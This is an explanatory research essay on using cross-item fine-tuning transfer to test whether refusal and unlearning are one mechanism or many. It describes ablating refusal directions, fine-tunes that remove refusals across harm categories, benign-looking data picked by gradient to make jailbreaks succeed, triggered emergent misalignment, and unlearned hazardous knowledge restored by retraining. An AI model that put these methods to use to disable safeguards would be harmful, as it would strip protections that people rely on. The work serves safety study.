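# Using the Transfer of Fine-Tuning Between Items to Test Whether a Safety Behaviour Is One Mechanism or Many

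## The question and the logic of the test

In a transfer test, researchers train a language model on one part of a behaviour and measure whether the rest of the behaviour also changes. They do this to find out whether the behaviour has one cause inside the model or several.

Refusal is a convenient example. Chat models refuse some requests, such as those for a phishing email, a virus, or a post that calls an ethnic group subhuman. Test sets sort these requests into harm categories. The CatQA test set has eleven, including fraud, malware, adult content and privacy violation. Suppose a researcher writes helpful answers to a few hundred fraud requests and trains a chat model on them until it stops refusing fraud. The training data contains no requests from the other ten categories, but the researcher measures refusals in those categories before and after training. The results would not prove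 whether one mechanism produced the refusals of both fraud and malware requests. A fall in malware refusals from 95% to 20% would suggest one mechanism, and a rate that stayed at 95% would suggest two.

### The basic concepts

A language model's weights are the billions of numbers that training sets, and they stay fixed while people use the model. Its activations are the numbers it computes, layer by layer, from those weights and the text it is processing, so they vary with the text. At each token (a word or piece of a word), a layer's activations form a long vector $x$.

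Researchers often look for a direction in these vectors that is associated with a behaviour. They usually average the activations over harmful requests and over harmless ones, then subtract the second average from the first to get a direction $r$. They can then steer the model by adding a multiple of $r$ to an activation vector $x$, which gives $x + \alpha r$, or ablate the direction by removing the component of $x$ along it, which gives $x - (x\cdot\hat r)\hat r$, where $\hat r$ is $r$ scaled to length one. To compare two directions, they take the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular.

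Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small, chosen set of examples. It changes the weights in small steps that make the example answers more probable. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide sets a minimum of ten examples and recommends starting with 50. Many of the experiments use LoRA, a method that takes less computing power. It leaves each original weight matrix $W$ unchanged and trains a small addition to it, so that the model computes with $W + BA$. For a $W$ of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers and a LoRA of rank 64, the thin matrices $B$ and $A$ together hold about 3% as many numbers as $W$.

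Unlearning is training meant to make a model lose chosen knowledge or behaviour while keeping the rest. In a transfer test on an unlearned model, the researcher reteaches the model some of the lost facts and checks whether the others return, which is the reverse of the fraud example.

An item is a unit of behaviour that one can train or test separately, such as a harm category or a fact. Held-out items are the ones left out of the fine-tuning data, and transfer (or spillover) is the change in them that the fine-tuning causes. If $b_j$ is the model's refusal rate on item $j$ before any fine-tuning, and $b_{j|i}$ the rate after fine-tuning on item $i$, the transfer from $i$ to $j$ is $b_{j|i} - b_j$. Repeating the experiment with each item in turn as the training item fills a transfer matrix. The numbers in this one are invented, in percentage points:

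| Trained on | Tested on fraud | Tested on malware | Tested on hate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | −90 | −75 | −70 |
| Malware | −80 | −92 | −65 |
| Hate | −10 | −8 | −88 |

A researcher who ran only the fraud experiment would report one mechanism, and a researcher who ran only the hate experiment would report several.

### Three things "one mechanism" can mean

Here, a mechanism is the set of internal parts of the model that change the behaviour when someone alters them. Refusing a harmful request involves at least three steps where such parts might be found. The model has to recognise that the request is harmful, switch from answering to declining, and produce the words of the refusal. If a learned part causes the switch by suppressing an answer the model could otherwise give, that part is an inhibitor. Categories of harmful request could share parts at any of these steps, and sharing at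 one step does not imply sharing at the next.

The view that refusal is a single thing goes back to Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They extracted one direction per chat model using the subtraction method above. When they ablated it at every layer and token, the models largely stopped refusing a set of 100 harmful instructions, and when they added it, the models refused harmless ones. This is strong evidence that something is shared, but it doesn't show which step the direction belongs to.

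Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated two of the steps by reading the activations at two points in the prompt. At the last token of the user's request, harmful requests that the model accepts lie close to harmful requests that it refuses. A few tokens later, at the end of the prompt, the accepted ones lie close to harmless requests. So a model can carry a signal of harm and still comply. The directions for harmfulness and refusal had a cosine of only about 0.1 in Llama 2, according to slides by Zhao and colleagues. When the researchers asked whether a request to make a cake could cause harm, steering the model by adding the harmfulness direction changed its answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

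A reader of a forum post about the work objected that "No" is an answer to that question, so the refusal direction had not made the model decline anything. Zhao and colleagues accepted part of this and replied that the direction may act at a shallow level, by eliciting refusal words directly. If so, some of what looks like a shared decision could be a shared way of producing output. The separation between the refusal and harmfulness directions also depends on where one measures it. In Llama-3.1-8B, *HARC* (2026) found the two tightly coupled in the middle layers and furthest apart in the late ones.

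In the same forum post, Zhao and colleagues report that harmfulness directions may vary between risk categories and that refusal directions are more consistent. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, looked more closely at recognition. They computed a harm direction for each of the eleven CatQA categories, subtracted the part along a general harm direction, and added the remainder to the activations of harmless requests. In all three models they tested, the remainders for hate and adult content were the most effective at making the model judge harmless requests as harmful, while several others had almost no effect. Recognition is therefore partly shared, but some categories also have their own signal. A stronger signal need not produce more refusals. In Qwen2.5-7B, the hate remainder raised judgements of harm by 60.6 percentage points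 but made the model refuse only 1.0% of the harmless requests, while the remainder for illegal activity raised them by 5.1 points and produced 7.1% refusals.

The opposite arrangement, with shared recognition and separate output, appears when the items are languages. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, studied Sarvam-30B, a model for English and Indian languages that sends each token through a few of its 128 "experts", or sub-networks. In the middle layers, the harm direction was nearly the same in all six languages tested, with cosines of 0.90 between English and the Indian languages. They then listed the ten experts in each language whose use correlated best with harm. On a scale where 1 means identical lists, the overlap between the English list and the others fell from 0.43 in layer 11 to 0.03 in layer 18, where the model writes the refusal. This evidence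 is correlational, and Kompella and Mahajan offer it only as a candidate explanation for why the model refuses in English and complies in another language.

The decision to refuse and the wording of the refusal can also vary separately. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for eleven kinds of non-compliance, from hate speech to questions too vague to answer. The directions differed, with cosines typically between 0.4 and 0.6, yet steering along any of them raised refusals in much the same way. The style of refusal changed with the direction, from moral disapproval with one to terse confusion with another. At the strongest setting the models refused nearly everything, including harmless requests, so the near-identical refusal rates at that setting are weak evidence, though the pattern was similar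 at lower strengths. Ablation results were less uniform. In Gemma 2, removing the direction for any one kind undid at most 14.1% of refusals of harmful requests, while removing a direction computed from all eleven kinds together undid 81.1%. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026), also on a Gemma 2 model, reports that removing finer-grained features tied to one category lowers refusal selectively in that category. Joad and colleagues conclude that refusal has a shared core with category-specific features around it, which seems a fair reading of the evidence so far.

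For a transfer test the decision step probably matters most, because that is where fine-tuning seems to act. Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions had little effect on its internal signal of harm. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, got a similar result by ablating the refusal direction in OLMo-3. This cut the refusal rate from 25% to zero but barely changed the model's score on moral judgement (0.73 against 0.75). A model that has stopped refusing in every category may therefore still recognise harm in all of them, and counting refusals would not reveal this.

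### The inference in both directions

If fine-tuning on fraud also reduces refusals of malware requests, some of the weights it changed must affect those refusals too (the gradients of the training process make this precise). *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) compared sets of harmless training examples that had identical answers but different prompts. The model's initial refusal rate on these prompts ranged from 6% in one set to 88% in another. Training on the often-refused prompts did more damage to the model's behaviour on held-out harmful requests. This would be expected if a single refuse-or-comply decision handled both harmless and harmful requests, and each training example pushed it toward complying.

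The main worry about this inference is that the fine-tuning may have added an override, a new, broad change that outweighs the existing mechanisms. Eleven categories could each have their own mechanism, and a general tendency to comply would still override all eleven.

LoRA fine-tuning can produce roughly this kind of change. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on tasks such as always picking the risky option, and examined the vectors that a LoRA in a single layer added to the activations. They compared the vectors added on a training example with those added on an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar, and nearly all of them lay along one line. The LoRA was in effect adding the same vector whatever the text was about, and this was often enough to produce the broad generalisation that earlier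 researchers had found surprising. None of these tasks involved refusal. Wang and colleagues also suspect that such vectors point toward concepts the original model already had, in which case an override need not introduce a new concept. But an existing concept of risk-taking is different from a mechanism that was producing the model's cautious answers.

Research on emergent misalignment gives a related reason for doubt. Emergent misalignment is the broad harmful behaviour that can appear after fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo and colleagues (2026) showed that a model can learn the narrow behaviour alone, but they added a term to the training objective to achieve this. The broad solution fitted the training data better and was more robust. Transfer may therefore reflect what is easiest to learn, and only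 indirectly how the original behaviour was built.

Absence of transfer supports the opposite inference, that the items have separate parts, but the training may just have been too weak. Refusal is a yes-or-no outcome, so a shared signal could drop a little in every category and still be high enough to trigger refusal in all the held-out ones, leaving the refusal count unchanged.

The training may also have spread only under certain conditions. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were ordinary. The model gave no misaligned answers to generic questions. When the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of answers were misaligned, compared with 0% for the matched question about a road trip. A training mix of 20% insecure computer code and 80% ordinary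 chat produced a larger effect of the same kind. Misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% on the standard questions but reached 22.3% when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. In both cases the training had spread well beyond recipes or code, but a researcher who used only the standard questions would have recorded no transfer. Controls, such as a second fine-tune on the same prompts with harmless answers, can narrow down these explanations.

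### Why the answer matters

If one mechanism serves every category, disabling it in one category disables it in all of them. In one practical case, *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) fine-tuned a coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, on three harmful data sets of 300 examples each, and found that refusal of harmful coding requests could fall severely even when the training data contained no harmful code. A company that lets customers fine-tune its models therefore cannot tell from the subject of a customer's data which safety behaviours are at risk.

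Sharing can also help. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), requests about malware and cyberattacks made up 2.1% of the safety training data, yet the rate of harmful answers to such requests fell from 24.2% to 3.8%. Because the training data included some of these requests, this is weaker evidence of transfer than a held-out test would give.

The answer also determines how much testing is enough. If safety scores in different categories rise and fall together, testing two or three categories can stand in for testing them all. OpenAI, which is now winding down its fine-tuning platform, instead checks each fine-tuned model in 13 safety categories and blocks it if too many examples fail in any one category. Published scores partly support this caution. *aiXamine* (2026), an evaluation of many models, found that Grok 3 scored above 90 in two safety categories of one test and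 below 70 in three others. Such uneven scores do not prove separate mechanisms, because a single refusal decision would also produce them if the model recognised some kinds of harm better than others. In that case, a good score on hate speech would be weak evidence of a good score on fraud, but a fine-tune that disabled the decision would remove refusals in both.

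## Why training on one item changes another

For a small enough training step, how training on fraud requests affects a model's responses to malware requests depends on a single number, which a researcher can in principle compute before training. This holds for any network that learns by gradient descent.

### The first-order formula

Write $\theta$ for the list of all the model's weights, and $p_i$ for the probability the model gives to the training answer on item $i$, say a helpful reply to a fraud request. The gradient $v_i = \nabla_\theta \log p_i$ is a list as long as $\theta$. Each entry is the rate at which $\log p_i$ rises when that weight rises. Gradient descent moves every weight in proportion to its entry, so one step with learning rate $\eta$ (a small number that sets the step size) changes the weights by

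$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, v_i .$$

The malware answer, item $j$, comes out of the same weights, so it changes too. As long as the step is so small that the gradients themselves hardly change, the effect on $\log p_j$ is each weight's movement times the sensitivity of $\log p_j$ to that weight, added up over all weights:

$$\Delta \log p_j \;\approx\; v_j\cdot\Delta\theta \;=\; \eta\,(v_i\cdot v_j).$$

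The inner product $v_i\cdot v_j$ is large when the two answers depend on the same weights in the same direction. It is near zero when they depend on different weights, or when agreement on some weights cancels disagreement on others. Dividing by the trained item's own change gives the share of that change that reaches the held-out item:

$$T_{i\to j} = \frac{v_i\cdot v_j}{v_i\cdot v_i}.$$

The empirical neural tangent kernel is the function that assigns such an inner product to every pair of inputs. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) defines it with the gradients of the model's output rather than of the log-probability. The kernel scores two inputs as similar if training on one changes the output on the other.

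Within one layer the score splits into two factors. Suppose the layer multiplies an activation vector $x$ by a weight matrix $W$, and let $\delta$ be the gradient of $\log p$ with respect to the layer's output. For a single token the gradient for $W$ is then $\delta x^\top$, and this layer contributes

$$(x_i\cdot x_j)\,(\delta_i\cdot\delta_j)$$

to the inner product. So the items overlap here if their prompts produce similar activations and their answers require similar corrections. Neither factor has anything to do with safety as such. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found a pattern that fits the first factor. The more the activations on training prompts and test prompts overlapped at the last prompt token, the more similarly fine-tuning shifted them.

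### The formula in a language model

A language model computes a raw score for every word in its vocabulary and then converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, take this conversion into account. After a step on prompt $x_i$ with answer $y_i$, the log-probabilities $\log\pi$ of all possible next words on another prompt $x_j$ change by

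$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot\mid x_j) \;\approx\; -\eta\; A(x_j)\,K(x_j,x_i)\,G(x_i,y_i).$$

$G$ is the model's predicted probabilities on the training prompt minus the training answer, so it measures how wrong the model still is. $K$ is the kernel, here a matrix because each word's score has its own gradient. $A$ converts changes in scores into changes in log-probabilities. For an answer of several words, the formula sums one such term per word, and the kernel depends on the answers as well as the prompts. Because the full sum takes a lot of compute, *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a study of models that refuse harmless requests, applies the formula only to the first word of the answer.

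$G$ and $A$ affect what a transfer test can detect. If the model gives the training word a probability of 0.5, the entry of $G$ for that word is −0.5. At a probability of 0.99 the entry is −0.01, so with the same kernel the effect on the held-out item is a fiftieth as large. $A$ affects how changes in the held-out item's scores alter its log-probabilities. Suppose the model refuses a malware request with probability 0.99 and complies with probability 0.01, and a training step on fraud raises the score for complying by 0.1. The log-probability of complying then rises by about 0.099, while that of refusing falls by only about 0.001, so a researcher who tracked only the refusal would see almost no change.

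Ren and Sutherland tested the account on small Pythia and Qwen models. They fine-tuned on 5,000 prompts with preferred answers and, every 25 updates, measured the log-probability of other answers to the training prompts. Paraphrases of the training answer became slightly more probable at first, and so did a random English sentence. Both fell later, as $G$ shrank and the training answer kept taking probability from other answers. Shuffled words, which resemble no training answer, fell from the start. The preferred answer to a *different* training question kept rising throughout, which Ren and Sutherland offer as an explanation for some hallucinations. Much of this spillover follows very general similarities between answers, such as being English sentences.

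### Overlap with safety-sensitive directions

The same geometry can describe what ordinary fine-tuning does to safety. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, start from a model that they assume already gives ideal answers. For one safety skill, they average the products $vv^\top$ over those answers to get a matrix $F$, the Fisher information. A small weight change $\Delta\theta$ then lowers the average log-probability of the ideal answers by about

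$$\tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^\top F\,\Delta\theta .$$

The first-order term is zero because the gradients of a model's own answers average to zero. The first-order formula still applies to any single answer, such as one helpful reply to a malware request.

Springer and colleagues found that $F$ is concentrated in a small number of directions. Weight changes along these do a lot of damage, and changes along the rest do little. A group of $k$ directions out of $N$ accounts for about $k/N$ of a random vector's squared length, which is practically nothing in a model with billions of weights. A random update would therefore almost always miss the damaging directions, but fine-tuning updates are not random.

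Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on seven data sets and measured the overlap by putting the finished weight change into the quadratic form above. Another model rated the fine-tuned models' answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5. When all weights were trained, the harmfulness of LLaMA-3.2-3B rose from 1.11 to between 1.38 and 1.77 on three ordinary data sets, 3.65 on bad medical advice, 3.82 on risky financial advice, and 4.51 on openly harmful examples. The overlap score was clearly higher for the medical, financial and openly harmful sets than for the ordinary ones. The seventh set contained 100 harmless-looking instructions chosen for their gradients. Training on it raised harmfulness to 3.70, but the overlap score did not clearly distinguish it from the ordinary sets. With LoRA, the score tracked harmfulness poorly.

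The score also grows with the square of the size of the weight change, so a data set can score higher just by moving the weights further, and the experiment does not control for this. A larger problem for deciding between one mechanism and many is that the experiment estimated only one set of sensitive directions, from 100 safe completions, although the theory gives each safety skill its own set. The experiment therefore does not show whether fraud and malware have the same sensitive directions.

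### Transfer need not show where a behaviour was stored

A model with a handful of weights shows how far overlap can mislead. Let the strength of refusal on item $i$ be

$$r_i = a + b_i ,$$

where the weight $a$ is shared by all items and $b_i$ belongs to item $i$ alone. Every item starts at $r = 4$. A researcher trains on $n$ items by gradient descent until each of them reaches 0, and then looks at an item that was not in the training data.

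All $n$ trained items change $a$, but only one changes each $b_i$, so $a$ moves $n$ times as far as any trained $b_i$. The two changes must add up to 4, so $a$ falls by $4n/(n+1)$ and each trained $b_i$ by $4/(n+1)$. The held-out item shares only $a$ with the others, so it falls by 2 when $n=1$ and by 3.6 when $n=9$.

The starting values of $a$ and $b_i$ appear nowhere in this calculation. The table shows two models that begin with the same behaviour, before and after training on nine items:

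| Where refusal starts | $a$ | Trained $b_i$ | Held-out $b_j$ | Held-out refusal $r_j$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the shared weight | 4 → 0.4 | 0 → −0.4 | 0 | 4 → 0.4 |
| In the separate weights | 0 → −3.6 | 4 → 3.6 | 4 | 4 → 0.4 |

In the lower row, every item had its own mechanism, and $a$ played no part in refusal. Training turned $a$ into an override that nearly cancels the held-out item's mechanism, which is still at full strength. The transfer and the weight difference are the same in both rows, but the original model differs. Setting $a$ to zero before fine-tuning would abolish refusal in the upper row and leave it unchanged in the lower one. In this model, transfer therefore gives no information about where the behaviour was stored. It depends on how easily training can change a shared weight and how many items contribute to that change.

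The number of items is easy to overlook when comparing experiments. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) spread a fixed amount of bad advice over four domains. This produced more broad misalignment than merging separately trained weight changes or training on equally diverse harmless data could explain. The paper has other evidence that a shared structure existed before training, but this result is weaker support for it, because transfer in the additive model also increases when more domains push on $a$, whatever $a$ did before training.

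The choice of optimiser also matters. Most language models are trained with Adam, which rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. Malladi and colleagues show that early in training this comes close to moving every weight by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. In the additive model, $a$ and every $b_i$ then fall by 2, so the held-out item falls by 2 however many items are in the training set. This assumes that every step uses all $n$ items. If each step uses only one item, $a$ moves at every step but each $b_i$ moves at only one step in $n$, which brings the held-out item's fall back to 3.6 for nine items. Real Adam averages its gradients over many steps, so its result should lie between these two.

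There are signs of a similar effect in real models. In one comparison in *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026), a model trained with the Muon optimiser memorised 65.0% of deliberately corrupted examples, against 32.9% with plain stochastic gradient descent, but did worse on the clean examples (88.9% against 93.4%). Muon seems to put more of the learning into single items and less into what they have in common. Still, everyday training choices may have a modest effect. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that, when all layers are trained, the relation between change in the training domain and change in another domain stays roughly the same across model families, sizes and common settings.

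### One gate, very different amounts of transfer

The additive model can give plenty of transfer without a shared mechanism. To see the reverse, let refusal pass through a gate:

$$r_i = g\, d_i .$$

Here $d_i$ is the model's signal that request $i$ is harmful, and $g$ is a shared weight that turns these signals into refusals. Setting $g$ to zero stops all refusals, so this model has one mechanism by the ablation test.

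A step on item $i$ moves $g$ in proportion to $d_i$, and $d_i$ in proportion to $g$. If all items have the same signal $d$, the share of the change that reaches a held-out item is

$$T = \frac{d^2}{d^2+g^2}.$$

Refusal strength is 4 in all three models, but $T$ is 0.5 when $g=d=2$, 0.94 when $g=1$ and $d=4$, and 0.06 when $g=4$ and $d=1$. A researcher judging by transfer would call the second model unified and the third fragmented, even though all three depend on a single gate. Training mostly changes whichever factor affects the output more per unit of change. When the gate is large, the easiest way to stop a refusal is to shrink that one item's signal.

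### What else raises or lowers the overlap

Real networks have close equivalents of the additive model's shared weight. Many layers add a bias term, a vector that is the same for every input. Its gradient is $\delta$ alone, so the factor $x_i\cdot x_j$ drops out, and training on one prompt can affect another that doesn't resemble it. If the training answers all begin with "Sure, here is", the corrections at those words are nearly the same, and a bias can make the phrase more likely after any prompt. The constant vector that Wang and colleagues found in LoRA fine-tunes works the same way.

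Format also has a large influence. Ren and Sutherland found that paraphrases that kept the original answer's format but changed its meaning usually ended up more probable than those that kept its meaning but changed its format. They also found that answers written by ChatGPT strongly influenced one another, regardless of content.

The effect also occurs with harmless data. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment by He and colleagues, who picked 100 harmless examples whose gradients resembled those of harmful answers. After fine-tuning on these examples, over 70% of attacks succeeded, compared with 13% after fine-tuning on 100 random ones. Lists, bullet points and maths questions were over-represented among the selected examples. Reddy and colleagues used gradient similarity to filter training data instead. When they removed the fifth of a large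 training set whose gradients most resembled those of unsafe answers, the success rate of an automated jailbreak against a small Llama model fell from 38% to 30%. Removing a fifth based on a language model's judgement of the content left it at 39%. So gradient similarity does detect something causal that the text of an example does not reveal. But the removed examples included a friendly reply to "hi" and a refusal of a request about illegal pornography, and what these share with unsafe answers is unlikely to be a safety mechanism.

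The gradients of almost any two pieces of text overlap somewhat. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, Nadaf computed the first Adam step for several data sets and measured its cosine with a shift toward misaligned answers on unrelated questions. The cosine was 0.0192 for insecure code, 0.0233 for ordinary chat and 0.0000029 for a random direction. A positive inner product with harmful behaviour therefore means very little by itself. A more informative comparison used identical code presented either without comment or as teaching material. The version without comment pushed harder toward misalignment on 69% of 75 groups of questions, by about 7% of the push that both versions had in common. To account for the background overlap, *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) computes the cosines between the gradients of 800 code examples and subtracts each column's average before looking for clusters.

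Training that lowers the probability of one answer, as many unlearning methods do, raises the probability of others, because probabilities must sum to one. Ren and Sutherland show that most of the lost probability goes to the answer that was already the most probable, especially if the penalised answer was unlikely to begin with. They call this the squeezing effect. In their runs of DPO, a method that raises preferred answers and lowers rejected ones, nearly all the answers they tracked became less likely, while the log-probability of the model's top choice at each word rose from −113 to −63. Many held-out answers can therefore become less likely even if no part of the model is specific to those answers.

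Other conditions, such as saturation, hide a mechanism that the items share. Once the model has learned the fraud answers, $G$ is close to zero, so further training on fraud has almost no effect on malware refusals, even if the two depend on exactly the same weights.

Transfer between two items can be unequal even when they share a weight, because the weight can affect their scores by different amounts. Suppose the refusal score is $a + b_1$ for fraud and $3a + b_2$ for hate speech. A gradient step that lowers the fraud score by 4 lowers $a$ and $b_1$ by 2 each, so the hate speech score falls by 6. A step that lowers the hate speech score by 4 lowers $a$ by only 1.2, so the fraud score also falls by 1.2. The inner product of the two gradients is the same in both directions, but their lengths differ, which makes the transfer matrix asymmetric.

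Finally, fine-tuning on one item can change another only through the weights it updates. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* found that training only the last three layers can preserve learning in the training domain without the unsafe transfer. This lack of transfer reflects the choice of layers, so it is not evidence of separate mechanisms.

### Where the first-order account fails

The formula describes one small step, but fine-tuning takes hundreds or thousands. According to Malladi and colleagues, the starting gradients can be used for all of them only if each step is small enough for the linear approximation and the gradients stay close to their original values. In 14 language tasks, fine-tuning often met both conditions when a prompt turned the task into filling in a missing word, as in the models' original training. These were classification tasks, which are very different from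 open-ended chat. Malladi and colleagues also cite a proof that no kernel describes the later stages of training with Adam and large batches.

Ren and Sutherland make a weaker assumption, that the relative influence of one example on the others stays fairly stable. They checked this directly in a small network that recognises handwritten digits, and the ranking of influences mostly held after an unstable early phase. For language models, the full kernel required too much computation, so they tracked a lower bound instead.

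The gated model shows what happens when the gradients do change. The table gives the fall in a held-out item while small steps of gradient descent take one trained item from 4 down to 0:

| Gate $g$ | Signal $d$ | Fall predicted from the first step | Actual fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 4 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Small steps keep the difference $g^2 - d_i^2$ constant, which determines where training ends. In the top row, $g$ and $d_i$ shrink together until both reach zero, and the closed gate ends refusal for every item. The first step predicted only half of that effect. In the bottom row, $d_i$ reaches zero while $g$ is still at 3.87, so the held-out item keeps nearly all its strength and more training would not have revealed the gate.

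How soon a real model departs from the linear prediction depends on how far its weights move from their original values. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, prove that the gap stays below a limit that grows with training time, and show that penalising movement away from the original weights can keep the linear version accurate. Too strong a penalty may hurt learning. *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) reports, from experiments that include a simple two-layer network, that large learning rates make the kernel less stable by turning its leading directions toward the training targets. The network's similarity scores then partly reflect what it has just learned.

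Something like this may happen in emergent misalignment. Reddy and colleagues compared the gradients of insecure and secure code with those of the harmful answers that appear after training on insecure code. They report the probability that a random insecure example resembles the harmful answers more than a random secure one does, where 0.5 means no relation. In Mistral-Small-24B, it was 0.431 before fine-tuning and 0.865 afterwards. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, it rose only from 0.552 to 0.604. The overlap in the original Mistral model would not have predicted the harmful answers. But the method uses only the last four blocks of the network, so it could have missed a connection in earlier ones.

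Nadaf's results look more favourable to the first-order view. The first-step reading correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with movement toward misaligned answers, up to step 375. But most of that correlation arose because some questions were easier to move than others, whatever the training data. The difference between insecure code and teaching material did not carry over to the model's free answers, of which 1.8–5.2% were misaligned after insecure code and 4.5–8.0% after the teaching version. The first step seems better at predicting which held-out questions will move than which data set will cause misalignment. Over a full run, it may also matter that broad solutions are easier to learn than narrow ones.

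Springer and colleagues analyse how fine-tuning can damage safety even when its gradient starts out perpendicular to the safety-sensitive directions. The gradient turns as the weights move, and if it turns toward those directions, the displacement along them grows with the square of the training time $t$. Damage grows with the square of the displacement, so early in training it grows at least as fast as $t^4$. At that rate, doubling the number of steps would multiply the damage by sixteen, compared with four if the gradient had overlapped with those directions from the start. They prove this for an idealised, continuous form of gradient descent, but did not test the fourth power on a real model because measuring how the gradient turns still takes too much computation.

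## Relearning some unlearned facts and testing the rest

Harm categories are awkward to use in a transfer test because their meanings overlap, so training on fraud may teach a model something about malware. Isolated facts avoid this problem. Knowing the year Pac-Man came out, for example, doesn't help a model work out the year Juan Carlos became king of Spain. Suppose an unlearned model can no longer give either year, and reteaching it the first also brings back the second. The second fact must then still have been in the weights, and relearning the first removed whatever was hiding it.

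Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, built a test on this idea.

### Splitting the facts in two

Deeb and Roger wanted to know whether unlearning removes a fact from the weights or only makes it harder to get out. They define removal through mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let $\theta$ be the trained weights and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. Unlearning has removed the answer if and only if

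$$I(U(\theta);\,Y)=0 .$$

If the organisation had been founded in 1949, the unlearned weights would be the same, apart from random variation in training. The definition covers only answers that nobody could guess from general knowledge.

This quantity is impractical to calculate for a real language model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack. They take a set of independent facts that the model knows and split it at random into two parts, $T$ and $V$. They unlearn both parts, retrain the model on $T$ alone, and test it on $V$. Earlier relearning tests often retrained models on the same facts they tested and measured how quickly accuracy returned. Those tests had no reliable baseline, because a model can also learn a fact from scratch. Since the facts in $T$ and $V$ are independent, retraining on $T$ cannot teach the model $V$, no matter how long it lasts.

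The result is a recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after retraining on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after retraining on } T}.$$

Retraining the original model as well controls for the benefit of practising the question format. The ratio doesn't correct for guessing, though, which gives 25% accuracy on questions with four options. If the original model scores 70%, an unlearned model that answers at random still has a recovery rate of 36%. A recovery rate of 88% then means an accuracy of 61.6%, which is about 81% of the way from guessing to the original model's score.

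Deeb and Roger used four data sets, mostly with the model Llama 3 8B:

| Data set | Facts | Where the model learned them |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Events of the 20th century and their years | Pretraining |
| MMLU | Exam questions, sorted into ten subject groups | Pretraining |
| WMDP-Deduped | Hazardous knowledge in biology and computer security | Pretraining |
| Random Birthdays | Invented people and their years of birth | Fine-tuning by the researchers |

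The third set comes from WMDP, a benchmark of dangerous knowledge, which Deeb and Roger filtered to remove questions that drew on the same facts. The filter was so strict that only 785 of 3,260 questions remained, and most of the questions it removed did not in fact overlap with others. They split each data set into five parts of 157 facts, using four (628 facts) as $T$ and one as $V$. In MMLU each part was a whole subject group, so $V$ came from a different field than anything in $T$, and the other five groups formed the retain set.

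Deeb and Roger compared three unlearning methods. Gradient difference makes the text to be forgotten less probable while training normally on the retain set. RMU pushes the model's activations on the text to be forgotten toward a fixed random vector and keeps its activations on other text unchanged. The third method trains the model on incorrect answers. They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5%. They unlearned the facts as plain sentences but retrained and tested on multiple-choice questions, since a model that has lost a fact should fail in any format.

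### What came back

On the three pretrained data sets, every method had a recovery rate of at least 88%. Protecting the retain set was not what limited the unlearning, because retraining on $T$ still brought back most of the held-out years even when Deeb and Roger made RMU so strong that retain accuracy fell to 25%.

For the invented birthdays, the recovery rate was again high for RMU, but below 35% for gradient difference and for training on incorrect answers. If the model had known nearly all the birthdays beforehand, guessing alone would give a rate of about 25%, so very little knowledge had returned after those two methods. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts in a shallow way that is easy to undo.

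They also retrained a model that had never learned the birthdays. Its best accuracy on $V$ was 31.2%, slightly above guessing, which confirms that training on $T$ teaches almost nothing about $V$. The pretrained data sets have no such control, because that would require a copy of Llama not trained on text about these events. The 88% figure therefore depends on how well the researchers kept related questions apart. RMU on the birthdays is the case in which both the control and the recovery are convincing.

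Deeb and Roger discovered by accident how sensitive the test can be. An earlier version of their birthday set contained a few duplicate names with different birthdays, and retraining on $T$ in that version recovered the forgotten information. When they replaced the duplicates after a reviewer asked about them, most of the recovery disappeared for two of the three methods. It isn't obvious why a few duplicates should matter so much.

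Another experiment tested whether the method works when a model hides only particular people's birthdays, rather than all birthdays. To create such a model, Deeb and Roger first taught it the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it reached 98% accuracy. They then froze that half to keep the knowledge in place, and trained the second half to unlearn some of the birthdays. The retain set was other invented people's birthdays, so the model had to hide some and keep others. After unlearning, accuracy was 35% on the forgotten birthdays and 82% on the retained ones. Retraining on $T$ quickly raised accuracy on the forgotten birthdays to 83%.

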